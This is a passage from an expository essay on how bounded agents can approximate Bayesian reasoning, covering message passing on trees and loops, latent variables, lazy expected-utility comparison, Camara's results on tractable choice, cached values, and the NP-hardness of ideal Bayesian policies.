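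In 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, showed how to update a tree-shaped network without computing the full table of joint probabilities. His method stores probabilities for each variable and passes short lists of numbers, called messages, between direct neighbours.

Suppose the gardener is still indoors when the cat comes in with wet paws. The chain runs from rain to grass to paws. As before, the probability of rain is 0.40, and the grass is wet after 91% of rainy nights and 26% of dry ones. The cat's paws are wet on 80% of mornings with wet grass and 10% of mornings with dry grass.

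The message from paws to grass is the probability of the observation in each case, 0.8 if the grass is wet and 0.1 if it is dry. Before the cat came in, the probability of wet grass was 0.52. Bayes' rule raises it to

$$\frac{0.52 \times 0.8}{0.52 \times 0.8 + 0.48 \times 0.1} = 0.90$$

The next message goes from grass to rain. It gives the probability of wet paws after a rainy night and after a dry one, averaged over the two states of the grass:

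$$\begin{aligned} \text{rain:}\quad & 0.91 \times 0.8 + 0.09 \times 0.1 = 0.737 \\ \text{no rain:}\quad & 0.26 \times 0.8 + 0.74 \times 0.1 = 0.282 \end{aligned}$$

Multiplying by the prior probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 and rescaling gives a 0.64 probability of rain. Enumerating all eight combinations of rain, grass and paws gives the same result. The second step did not involve the cat, because the message from the grass already included all the information about rain that the paws could provide.

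Pearl's method avoids counting the same evidence twice. With rain now at 0.64, the predicted probability of wet grass is 0.67. Combining that prediction with the wet paws would give 0.94, but this would count the paws twice, because they had already made rain more probable. Pearl's method keeps the evidence from below a variable separate from the expectations from above it, and when it sends a message back down a branch, it divides out whatever that branch contributed. The update then ends after a single pass.

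For yes-or-no variables with two children each, one update takes 16 multiplications. A tree of 300 such variables, each updated once on the way up and once on the way down, needs fewer than 10,000 multiplications, while enumeration would have to go through 2 × 10^90 worlds. The result is also exact, so on a tree a bounded agent can hold the same beliefs as an agent that enumerates every world.

### How far the messages travel

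Even 10,000 multiplications per observation would be wasteful if most of them changed nothing. Wentworth and Lorell expect that messages usually die out long before they reach most of the model. In their example, a bird flying past the office window gives no information about the price of gasoline.

A symmetric chain shows when this should happen. Each variable copies the one before it, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it flips to the opposite value, and without evidence each value is equally likely. If the agent gives one variable a probability $p$ of being "yes", the probability for the next one is

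$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each link multiplies the influence of an observation by 0.8. The table shows how much a distant variable's probability differs depending on whether the agent saw "yes" or "no" at the start of the chain.

| Links from the observation | Flip probability 0.1 | Flip probability 0.01 | No flips |
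|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.36 | 1 |

In the first column, a "yes" moves the variable ten links away only from 0.50 to 0.55, and from 18 links on the change is below one percentage point. An agent that ignores such small changes can stop there, even if the chain has a million variables. (It is then an approximate match for the enumerating agent, no longer an exact one.)

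In the last column, the influence never fades. Pfeffer and colleagues give the example of an infinite chain in which every variable equals the next. However much of the chain their method expands, the bounds on the answer stay at 0 and 1. Deterministic links are also common in ordinary life. Someone who learns that the clocks went back last night has to revise every belief that relied on the kitchen clock, from when the shop opens to whether the train has gone.

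Weak influences can also add up. Suppose each variable has two children instead of one, so that ten levels down there are 1,024 variables, each only faintly related to the one at the top. *Survey: Information flow on trees* gives the exact condition under which the bottom level, taken as a whole, still carries information about the top however deep the tree is. With $b$ children per variable, it is

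$$b(1-2\varepsilon)^2 > 1$$

For two children and a flip probability of 0.1, the left side is 1.28, so the information survives, and a simple majority vote among the bottom variables recovers some of it. With a flip probability of 0.2, the left side is 0.72 and the information vanishes. An economist can learn a great deal about inflation from ten thousand households' shopping bills, even though each bill alone is almost uninformative. An agent that discarded every message below some threshold would lose the information that such weak messages carry together.

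Whether most messages die out therefore depends on how noisy the links are and how many of them converge on the same variable. Wentworth and Lorell use the bird as an illustration and don't measure how often messages die out in real models. The claim that most do seems right for most randomly chosen pairs of facts, but much less clearly right for the facts an agent has reason to think about.

### Loops

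Pearl's guarantee fails when two variables are connected by more than one path. Suppose the gardener fits a rain sensor that switches the sprinkler off in wet weather. Rain now affects the grass both directly and through the sprinkler, so the three variables form a loop. A message can travel around the loop and be counted again as if it were new evidence.

For example, three neighbouring flower beds are each equally likely to be wet or dry at the start. The model multiplies the weight of a world by 0.9 for every pair of beds that match and by 0.1 for every pair that differ. A sensor in the first bed then reports "wet", which is twice as likely if the bed is wet as if it is dry. The correct probability that the first bed is wet is now 0.67. But message passing sends the report through the other two beds and back to the first, in both directions, and the agent's probability for that bed settles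 at 0.87. The agent is right that the bed is more likely wet than dry, but it is far too confident.

Loopy message passing often works much better than this example suggests. Engineers use it to decode turbo codes, a very successful type of error-correcting code. Murphy and colleagues tried it on four networks full of loops and compared its answers with exact ones. On two artificial networks and on ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care, the messages always settled, after about 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the probabilities were close to the correct ones. On QMR-DT, the messages did not settle in any of the four cases tested. Nearly every disease's probability jumped back and forth between two quite different values, and the correct value was not always between them.

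The diseases' low prior probabilities, around one in a thousand, seemed to cause the oscillation. When Murphy and colleagues replaced them with random priors between 0 and 1, the same network settled in all four cases and gave good answers. With the original priors, averaging the two alternating values gave poor results. Damping the changes from round to round made oscillation less likely, but several of the resulting probabilities were badly wrong. This is a problem for an account of real agents, because doctors and mechanics have to reason about rare causes.

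Theorists have found conditions that rule out such oscillation. Mooij and Kappen (2007), in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, proved that the messages settle on a single answer, whatever their starting values, if the links are weak enough. If every variable has $d$ neighbours and every link has the same flip probability, their condition becomes

$$(d-1)(1-2\varepsilon) < 1$$

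A ring with flip probability 0.1 meets the condition, since 0.8 is less than 1. A grid in which each variable has four neighbours meets it only if the flip probability is above one third, which means the facts must be very loosely connected. Settling on a single answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, as the ring of three flower beds shows.

One can correct the answer by adding back the loops' contributions, shortest first. *Beyond Belief Propagation* (2025) tests this on a standard model of magnetism, a grid of small magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. The contributions shrank exponentially as the loops got longer, but more slowly where the magnets were strongly aligned.

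The closest thing to a proof of Wentworth and Lorell's expectation comes from quantum physics. In *Algorithmic Locality of Quantum Tensor Network Belief Propagation*, Midha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that describe the joint state of many quantum particles. They proved that, if the connections are weak enough, the effect of a local change on the messages falls off rapidly with distance, even in networks with loops, so it is enough to update the messages nearby. They also proved that, under a stricter limit on the connections, adding loop corrections gives accurate answers in polynomial time. For strong connections, the general problem is known to be hard. The theorem concerns quantum states, and nobody has shown that the connections in an agent's model of everyday life are weak enough for a similar result to apply.

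Exact methods can handle loops too, by merging variables into clusters until the clusters form a tree, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. Wentworth and Lorell need an algorithm that handles loops, reusable submodels and occasional strong links together, and they call finding one an open problem.

### Latent variables

A latent variable is one that the agent neither observes nor controls but includes in its model to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of trees. Things with bark tend to have leaves, roots and a branching trunk. An agent could store how each trait relates to all the others, but it is simpler to suppose that some things are trees and that trees tend to have all these traits.

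With 20 yes-or-no traits that all depend on one another, the agent needs 2^20 − 1 numbers, over a million, to represent its beliefs. If the traits are independent once the agent knows whether something is a tree, it needs only 41: one for how common trees are and two for each trait. Updating also becomes much easier. Direct links between every pair of traits would make 190 connections and many loops. Linking each trait only to the latent variable, whether something is a tree, makes 20 connections and no loops, so message passing is exact. Pearl had already described intervening variables in 1982 as summaries that let each local calculation use only a few sources of data.

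The independence has to hold at least roughly. Needles and cones go together even among trees, so an agent that cares about these features needs another latent variable for conifers. Early biologists did something similar when they explained the many similarities between species by shared ancestry. They inferred some relationships wrongly, but their way of organising the evidence was sound.

However, observations don't force an agent to use any particular latent variable. Suppose two agents watch someone roll a die that may be biased. The first agent's model has a latent variable for the bias, a set of six unknown probabilities, and initially treats every such set as equally likely. The second agent's model has only rolls. It uses the rule that, after $k$ sixes in $n$ rolls, the probability that the next roll is a six is

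$$\frac{k+1}{n+6}$$

The first agent's calculations lead to the same rule. Both agents give two sixes in a row a probability of 1/6 × 2/7 = 1/21, and they agree about every other sequence of sixes and non-sixes. (Similar rules for the other five faces extend this to all sequences.) They would therefore bet the same way on the rolls. The second model looks much more complicated because each roll depends on all the earlier ones, but either agent only needs to store a running tally of the rolls.

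Wentworth and Lorell suggest that, in practice, minds mostly converge on similar latents. A commenter on the post objected that this is easy to believe about people who share a language and a culture, but that people from more distant cultures have words, such as some for emotions, that are hard to translate.

A year later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when convergence is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent has a latent variable that explains everything the parts have in common, so that the parts are independent given the latent. Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is also redundant, meaning that either part alone determines it.

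To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is redundant. Then it is information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. All shared information goes through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_2$ is independent of $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. He can also use $X_2$. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine her latent.

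The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it accurately from any sizeable portion of the gas, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common. The bias of a die also nearly meets them if we split 1,000 rolls into two halves, because each half gives about the same estimate. The second agent's tally from either half would therefore nearly determine the value of the first agent's bias variable, even though the second agent has no such variable. Many latents don't meet both conditions, and for some pairs of observations no natural latent exists.

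### What the agent values

Two models that make the same predictions can still differ in ways that matter to people, because, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, people's utilities usually depend on latent variables. For example, someone who wants their spouse to be happy does not just want the spouse to look happy.

Two gardeners can make identical predictions about a soil moisture meter, including what it will read if someone stands it in a glass of water, but want different things. The first has a latent variable for the moisture in the soil and wants that moisture to be high. The second predicts readings directly from earlier readings, the weather and their own actions. Nothing in the second gardener's model represents the soil, so this gardener can only want high readings. Both water the bed when there is no glass of water nearby, but if there is one, the second gardener puts the meter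 in it. Both are Bayesian by the behavioural definition, and no one can tell from their predictions which of them cares about the soil.

The definition doesn't require latents to correspond to anything real. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent whose model describes Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, and whose utility is the number of moving patterns called gliders. If someone connected this agent to a light sensor and a motor in an office, most of its predictions would be wrong and it would do nothing interesting, but it would still be a valid Bayesian agent.

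Natural latents only partly narrow the gap. While the meter is in the ground, readings from either half of the bed nearly determine the soil's moisture, so we could find what the first gardener values among the second gardener's variables. Once the meter is in the glass, we can no longer learn anything about the soil from its reading. The redundancy condition then fails, so we lose the guarantee in exactly the situation where the two gardeners act differently.

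## How can an agent choose the best action without computing its full expected utility?

The textbook procedure for choosing an action computes the utility of every action in every possible world, and accurate beliefs don't shorten that calculation. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* suggests that an agent can shorten it by comparing options only where they differ and by storing the results of earlier calculations.

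### Comparing options only where they differ

An agent can choose the best action by computing only the difference in expected utility between its options. Wentworth and Lorell call this "lazy" maximisation, because the agent can do it without evaluating most of its model. In their post's example, someone choosing between a lamb karahi and a sisig burrito for lunch cares about many things, from their father's collection of old milk bottles to tiny genetically engineered dragons that may exist one day. The full expected utility of the karahi includes all of them, but the dragons are just as likely after a burrito, so they don't affect the choice.

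Suppose the person's utility is a sum of 1,000 terms, one for each thing they care about. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the terms are correlated, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$

$$EU(a) - EU(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \big( E[u_i \mid a] - E[u_i \mid b] \big)$$

If lunch affects only three of the terms, the other 997 differences are zero. Suppose the karahi is better by 2 units on taste and by 0.5 on how alert the person will feel in the afternoon, but worse by 3 on cost. The total difference is −0.5, so the burrito is the better order. The agent needs only those three differences to choose, not its total utility.

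The agent can find the terms that matter by following the arrows in its model forwards from the action. Anything it cannot reach this way has a difference of exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell expect the other differences to shrink quickly as they spread, much like the messages in an update. Almost any future event could depend on lunch, since leaving the restaurant five minutes later changes whom one meets on the way back. But the agent usually has no reason to expect better meetings after a burrito, so the expected difference is still about zero. Shubatt and Yang (2024) use a related idea in their theory of human mistakes, in which people find options easier to compare when they are more alike feature by feature.

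The shortcut runs into trouble when utility multiplies things together. The burrito saves 3 units of money, and the calculation above assumed that each of these is worth one unit of utility. If a unit of money is instead worth $m$, then

$$EU(\text{karahi}) - EU(\text{burrito}) = 2 + 0.5 - 3m$$

With $m = 1$ the burrito is better by 0.5, as before, and with $m = 0.5$ the karahi is better by 1. The value of $m$ depends on the person's savings, their rent and how secure their job is. The agent has to take these into account even though lunch has no noticeable effect on them. It could ignore $m$ only if $m$ multiplied all three differences, because $m$ would then change the size of the total but not its sign.

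The agent only needs to know whether $m$ is above or below 0.83. People rely on a stored, rough sense of what money is worth to them instead of going through their finances before every meal. That stored value can be out of date.

### Many decisions at once

Comparing differences takes little computation if there are two options, but a shopper who chooses one of three amounts for each of 30 products has 3^30 possible baskets, about 200 trillion. If each product adds a separate term to the shopper's utility, the shopper can choose the best amount of each product in turn, which takes only 90 evaluations. Economists call choosing this way narrow choice bracketing. It seems to be common. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports experiments in which the choices of 40–43% of subjects fitted narrow bracketing, while at most 16% fitted broad bracketing, which takes the connections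 between decisions into account.

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) worked out when an agent can avoid going through all the baskets. In this model, an agent faces many decisions at once, each with its own short list of gambles, and the probabilities are given. The agent is rational if its choices maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, however it makes those choices. Wentworth and Lorell use the same kind of behavioural definition. The agent is tractable if some program can make all its choices in polynomial time.

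Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric preferences, which means that the agent doesn't mind which source a given amount comes from. An investor usually feels this way about income from different assets. If P does not equal NP, a symmetric agent can be both rational and tractable only if its utility is additively separable:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

Such an agent behaves exactly as if it bracketed narrowly. For symmetric preferences, there is a simple test. Utility is additively separable if, for all amounts $a$ and $b$ and whatever the other amounts are,

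$$u(a,a,\dots) + u(b,b,\dots) = u(a,b,\dots) + u(b,a,\dots)$$

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ passes with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, since both sides equal 2. The product $x_1 x_2$ fails, because the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

The test detects whether the agent cares how its gambles are correlated. Camara gives the example of someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. A coin is flipped once, and for each of two fruits, this person chooses beforehand whether to receive it on heads or on tails. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees a piece of fruit, while choosing heads for both provides fruit only half the time. Someone who considers each fruit in isolation sees a 50% chance either way, and so may well choose the same side for both.

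The best choice is obvious with two fruits, but with many it can be as hard as solving MAX 2-SAT, an NP-hard logic puzzle. The solver is given a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and has to satisfy as many as possible. To turn the puzzle into a choice of gambles, Camara makes each condition an equally likely state of the world and each letter a decision between two tickets. The "true" ticket for A provides a piece of fruit in every state whose condition is satisfied if A is true, and the "false" ticket does the same if A is false. The person gets fruit in a state if at least one chosen ticket provides it there, so the probability of getting fruit equals the share of conditions satisfied. Anyone who could always choose the best tickets quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Camara proved that a construction of this kind exists for every symmetric utility function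 that fails the test.

The theorem excludes many preferences that are common in economics. An investor who cares only about total income passes the test only if each extra unit of income is always worth the same, which makes the investor indifferent to risk. So unless P equals NP, a risk-averse investor can't maximise expected utility over every possible set of gambles in a reasonable time.

But few investors have to deal with every possible set of gambles. Camara points out that a program can memorise the best choice for any finite list of problems, so the theorem has no implications for a single problem or a fixed collection of them. Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) also answers the objection that complexity theory focuses too much on the worst case. If a method took a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest, a sensible person would stop after a minute and pick something reasonable.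 This person's choices would be tractable, but they would be neither rational by the standard definition nor Bayesian by the exact-match definition, because both require the best choice every time. The theorem doesn't show how well an agent could do on the problems it usually faces.

### When some decisions are connected

Most people's preferences are not symmetric, which allows some choices to depend on others without making the best action too hard to find. Camara describes a consumer who chooses where to live and what to buy. Gasoline is worth more in Los Angeles than in Chicago, and snow boots are worth more in Chicago. The consumer can't decide on boots separately from gasoline, because a gasoline shortage might be a reason to stay in Chicago, where boots are more useful. But once the city is fixed, the purchases are independent of one another, so the consumer can plan the best purchases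 for each city and then compare the cities. With five cities and 30 products in three amounts each, that takes 5 × 30 × 3 = 450 evaluations of single amounts and a comparison of five totals, instead of a search through about 10^15 combinations.

Camara generalised this to a method called dynamic choice bracketing. The decisions can be drawn as a diagram, with a point for each decision and a line between any two that the agent cannot value separately. The diagram's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points that can remain after deleting points and merging neighbouring ones until every remaining point has a line to every other. Camara proved that the agent can maximise expected utility in polynomial time if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, though the program may need some advice prepared in advance for each size of problem. In the example of the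 cities, the Hadwiger number stays the same however many products there are.

Camara also argued that no looser limit would suffice, but that proof assumed a version of the exponential time hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form under a conjecture from 1990. Camara's limit would probably hold in the same way. The refutation doesn't help real agents, since *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type bring no gain on 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The refutation also doesn't affect the theorem about symmetric preferences, which assumes only that P does not equal NP.

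In Camara's model, choosing is hard because of the number of combinations. Liu (2026) found in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that choosing can be hard even with a few fixed actions, if the agent has to work out what its evidence means.

### What an agent with other preferences gives up

An agent whose utility function doesn't separate in either of these ways can still make quick choices that maximise expected utility, but for some utility function other than its own. Or it can try to do reasonably well by its own utility function, and accept that no utility function fits all its choices. Camara shows that an agent that takes the first option can do very badly by its own utility function.

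Suppose an investor makes 100 decisions and has utility equal to the square root of total income. There are 102 equally likely states of the world. Each decision is a choice between a "shared" ticket, which pays 1 in the same two states as every other shared ticket, and an "own" ticket, which pays 1 in a single state where no other ticket pays. In isolation, the shared ticket is better because it pays twice as often. An investor who brackets narrowly and likes income therefore picks 100 shared tickets. This investor receives 100 units of income in each of two states, worth only 10 units of utility per state, and nothing in the other 100 states.

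Another investor uses a greedy method, making the decisions one at a time, taking earlier choices into account and assuming that later ones will pay nothing. The investor first chooses a shared ticket. All the remaining choices are own tickets, because a second shared ticket would only raise utility from 1 to 1.41 in two states, whereas an own ticket raises it from 0 to 1 in one state.

| Decisions | Expected utility, narrow bracketing | Expected utility, greedy method |
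|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.9999 |

In this example, the greedy investor happens to find the best possible combination. In general, Camara proved that the greedy method achieves at least half of the best possible expected utility, provided that more is never worse and that returns diminish. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no agent that is both rational and tractable can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible expected utility, however small, for many utility functions, including the square root. The greedy investor ranks options roughly as a dictionary orders words, so even a tiny improvement in the first decision outweighs everything later. No continuous utility function produces such a ranking.

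An agent can compute both the bracketed choice and the greedy choice and take whichever is better by its own utility. It then never does worse than the rational and tractable agent, and sometimes does far better. This is a difficulty for the behavioural definition, because a designer who wanted a fast agent with these preferences to do well would have good reason to build one that isn't Bayesian.

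### Stored values

Many decisions come one after another, and an agent that plans ahead has to consider every sequence of actions. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman popularised, avoids this by working backwards and storing what each situation is worth. If $r(s,a)$ is the immediate utility of action $a$ in state $s$, the value of the state is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

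An agent can use the Bellman equation to choose the best action by looking only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already includes the expected utility of everything that comes later.

A gardener who grows tomatoes to sell may have a packet of seeds, a tray of seedlings or a ripe crop. Selling at any stage ends the project, and so does losing the plants. The gardener can sell the seeds for 4 units, or sow them at a cost of 1 with an 80% chance of getting seedlings. The gardener can sell the seedlings for 5, or tend them at a cost of 2 with a 75% chance of getting a crop, which sells for 12.

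The gardener can work backwards from the crop, which is worth 12. Tending the seedlings is worth −2 + 0.75 × 12 = 7, more than the 5 from selling them. Sowing is worth −1 + 0.8 × 7 = 4.6, more than the 4 from selling the seeds. So the gardener should sow the seeds, tend the seedlings and sell the crop.

Then the price of tomatoes falls from 12 to 4. The gardener updates the value of a crop but forgets about the seedlings.

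| State | Value before the fall | Correct value after it | Value in the gardener's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Seedlings | 7 (tend) | 5 (sell) | 7 |
| Seeds | 4.6 (sow) | 4 (sell) | 4.6 |

The gardener looks up the value of seedlings, finds 7 and sows the seeds. Once the seedlings are up, the gardener looks one step further and finds that tending them is worth only −2 + 0.75 × 4 = 1, so the gardener sells them for 5. Sowing and then selling has an expected value of −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3, which is less than the 4 the seeds would have sold for. The gardener has also dropped a plan without learning anything new, which is the dynamic inconsistency that the derivation of Bayes' rule excludes.

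The gardener can lose money repeatedly if a neighbour buys seedlings at 5 and sells them at 6. The gardener buys a tray for 6 because its stored value is 7. Once the gardener owns the tray, selling it for 5 looks better than tending it. The gardener loses one unit over the two trades and will repeat them for as long as the stored value stays at 7.

### Finding and repairing conflicts

Wentworth's companion post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) explains how an agent could notice such a mistake without recomputing everything. A cache is a store of results that a program has already worked out. Wentworth starts with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries in the cache are 3, 5 and 11, something is wrong, because 3 + 5 is not 11. Nobody needs to look at the rest of the cache to see this. (The three entries alone don't show which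 of them is wrong, though.)

The Bellman equation provides the same kind of check for values. The gardener's entry for seedlings is 7, but it should be 5, the larger of 5 and 1. The entry for seeds is 4.6, which passes its check as long as seedlings are listed at 7. Once the seedlings entry is corrected to 5, the seeds entry should be the larger of 4 and 3, and changing it to 4 completes the repair. An entry can therefore pass its own check and still be wrong. The values are certain to be right only if every entry passes and the final values match the agent's utility.

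Repairs can also stop early. If the seeds had sold for 5 all along, selling them would have been the best choice both before and after the fall in price, so their value would not have changed. But some values affect nearly everything. When someone loses their job, money becomes worth more to them, so every stored judgement about whether something is worth its price may be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell accept that resolving an inconsistency may take a lot of thinking. They add that an agent could also store the results of belief updates, and its beliefs could then become inconsistent in the same way.

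Wentworth suggests that people's stored values come partly from experience and partly from other people. Someone who hears that broccoli is healthy may come to value broccoli directly. Someone who hears that spreading a certain idea is very important may start spreading it, even if that does not advance their deeper goals.

The checks don't depend on what the agent ultimately wants. Wentworth imagines a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99, using four permitted operations, and only the final number counts. From 23, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. So the value of holding 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest value of holding any of those four numbers at turn 6, whichever final numbers the player likes. If a system's stored values break this rule, they aren't the correct values for any goal about the final number.

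Choices alone can sometimes limit which values an observer can attribute to a system. Suppose a system always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. These choices make sense only if the system values all three foods equally. This inference works only for goals about final outcomes. If utility can also depend on the steps along the way, the observer can always suppose that the system values the trades themselves.

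Wentworth's post suggests that an agent whose values aren't even roughly coherent won't come close to maximising any utility function, though it doesn't work out the case of probability or approximation. An agent whose values are roughly coherent might not come close either, because small errors can build up. Over ten turns, if each entry misses its equation by up to 0.1, the error in the first entry can reach 1.

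An agent that relies on stored values can depart far from strictly Bayesian behaviour, as the gardener does by buying at 6 and selling at 5. Wentworth and Lorell accept this departure. Stored values also make their account of human inconsistency harder to test, because someone can explain almost any odd choice by supposing that a stored value was out of date. To predict anything, the account would have to specify which values people store and what prompts them to check them.

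### One entry for every state

Storing values saves a lot of computation in Wentworth's game. Ten turns with four operations give 4^10 possible sequences, over a million, but the agent needs to store only 1,100 values, one for each of the 100 numbers at the start and after each turn. With twenty turns, it would need 2,100 values, while the number of sequences would rise to about a trillion.

The Bellman equation reduces the computation needed to plan over many time steps, but not the computation needed to handle many possible states. If a state is described by 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^300 possible states, and storing a value for each amounts to the original enumeration. An agent that can't observe the state directly needs even more values, one for every set of probabilities it might come to hold. The equation also ignores the effort of looking up and comparing values, and it can fail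 once the effort of thinking is counted.

A bounded agent therefore has to store values for parts of the world and combine them, or learn a rule that estimates the value of states it has never encountered, as many trained neural networks do. Adding the values of the parts gives the exact total only if the agent's preferences separate in the way Camara's theorem describes. For example, a second tray of seedlings may be worth 5 to a gardener with an empty plot and nothing to one whose plot is full, so a single stored value for a tray will be wrong for at least one of them.

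## Does defining the agent by its behaviour avoid the cost of computing that behaviour?

A behavioural definition lets the agent use any program that produces the right policy, but this doesn't help if the policy itself is hard to compute. NP-hardness is a property of a mapping from inputs to outputs, so it applies to every program that computes the mapping. If the ideal Bayesian policy is NP-hard to compute and P does not equal NP, no program can compute it in polynomial time, whether the program enumerates worlds, passes messages or uses a method not yet discovered.

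### Why a Bayesian policy can be NP-hard

Suppose a closed cupboard contains $n$ switches, each set by a fair coin toss. A list of rules applies to the switches, and each rule mentions at most three of them. One rule might require that switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on or switch 9 is on. One more coin toss decided whether a lamp on the cupboard door is in rule mode or test mode. In rule mode, the lamp lights if the switches satisfy every rule. In test mode, it lights if every switch is on. The agent reads the rules, sees that the lamp is lit and considers whether the lamp is in rule mode.

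If $N$ of the $2^n$ possible settings satisfy all the rules, the lamp lights with probability $N/2^n$ in rule mode and $1/2^n$ in test mode. The two modes were equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{rule mode} \mid \text{lit}) = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

With three switches and the rules "1 is on or 2 is on" and "1 is off or 3 is on", four of the eight settings satisfy both rules, and the probability is 0.8. The probability is 0 if no setting satisfies the rules and at least one half if any setting does.

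Now someone offers the agent a ticket that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if the lamp is in rule mode. A Bayesian agent buys the ticket exactly when at least one setting satisfies all the rules. Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3-SAT, an NP-hard logic problem. Any program that always makes the Bayesian choice about the ticket therefore solves 3-SAT.

The argument needs only one model for each number of switches, rather than a new model for each list of rules. This matters because a real agent might have only one model. The model has a yes-or-no variable for every possible rule, which records whether the rule is on the list, and the agent observes these variables when it reads the list. With 100 switches, there are about 1.3 million possible rules about three different switches, so the model is large but not exponentially large.

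*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It also cites Dan Roth's 1996 proof that a version of the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. Counting arises in the lamp example because an agent that knows the exact probability $p$ of rule mode can calculate the number of solutions, $N = p/(1-p)$. The agent's choice about a single ticket reveals less, but an observer could find $N$ by offering tickets at many different prices.

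In *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, Shimony (1994) proved that finding the most probable explanation of some evidence remains NP-hard even when the shape of the network is restricted in various ways. Shimony also used the same technique to strengthen Cooper's result.

Planning can be harder still. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning in worlds whose states can be listed. If the agent always sees which state the world is in, planning is tractable using the Bellman equation. If its observations leave it unsure of the state, planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include everything in NP and probably much more. Planning is this hard because a plan has to cover every sequence of observations. With two possible observations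 per step, there are about 10^15 sequences after 50 steps, even if the world has only a hundred states.

### The argument from bird flight

Psychologists had a similar debate long before Wentworth and Lorell's post. In 1990 John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis. The researcher specifies what a mental ability is for, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best possible behaviour and compares it with what people do. The derived behaviour is often NP-hard to compute. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued that this doesn't matter. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) quote this argument at length in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* before criticising it.

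Chater and Oaksford's main example comes from the vision scientist David Marr. Aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wing. The equations are very hard to solve, but birds don't have to solve them, because evolution kept the wings that worked. Zoologists likewise explain foraging by working out the best way for an animal to find food, without supposing that the animal does the same calculation. Economists don't suppose that shoppers do game theory. On this view, the optimal policy is a tool for explaining why some behaviour succeeds. People "simply have to use successful algorithms", and need not be able to show that the algorithms succeed.

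This is a good argument against inferring that behaviour must be difficult because the theory behind it is. The best rule for the moisture sensor can be followed with one wire, even though working it out took some probability theory. The same could be true of much more complicated policies.

But in the cupboard case, following the rule is the hard part. Each list of rules needs its own answer, and no procedure gives the right answer to every list in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Nothing suggests that a bird solves an NP-hard problem when it flies, so its success at flying is not evidence that an agent could solve one.

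### Five meanings of "as if"

Chater and Oaksford hold that people act "as if" they had made the rational calculation. Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things this could mean and conclude that none of them avoids the difficulty of computing the behaviour.

The brain might produce the right output by a physical process that isn't computation, but van Rooij and colleagues say that similar claims about other physical systems have never held up. Some researchers have claimed, for example, that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of points, and that proteins solve NP-hard problems when they fold. Van Rooij and colleagues add that NP-hard problems stay intractable for neural networks and even for quantum computers, though the claim about quantum computers is widely believed but unproved. Chater and Oaksford probably didn't have a non-computational process in mind, since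 they say that people use algorithms.

The calculation could instead be unconscious and look nothing like probability theory on paper. Some psychologists model reasoning as activity spreading through a neural network, or as random sampling, and can prove that these processes reach the ideal answer given unlimited time. This meaning is the closest to Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that an agent's internals may look very different from the textbook picture. But NP-hardness applies to unconscious algorithms too. If a simulation of such a process is fast and accurate, it must have been tested on an easier subset of the problems.

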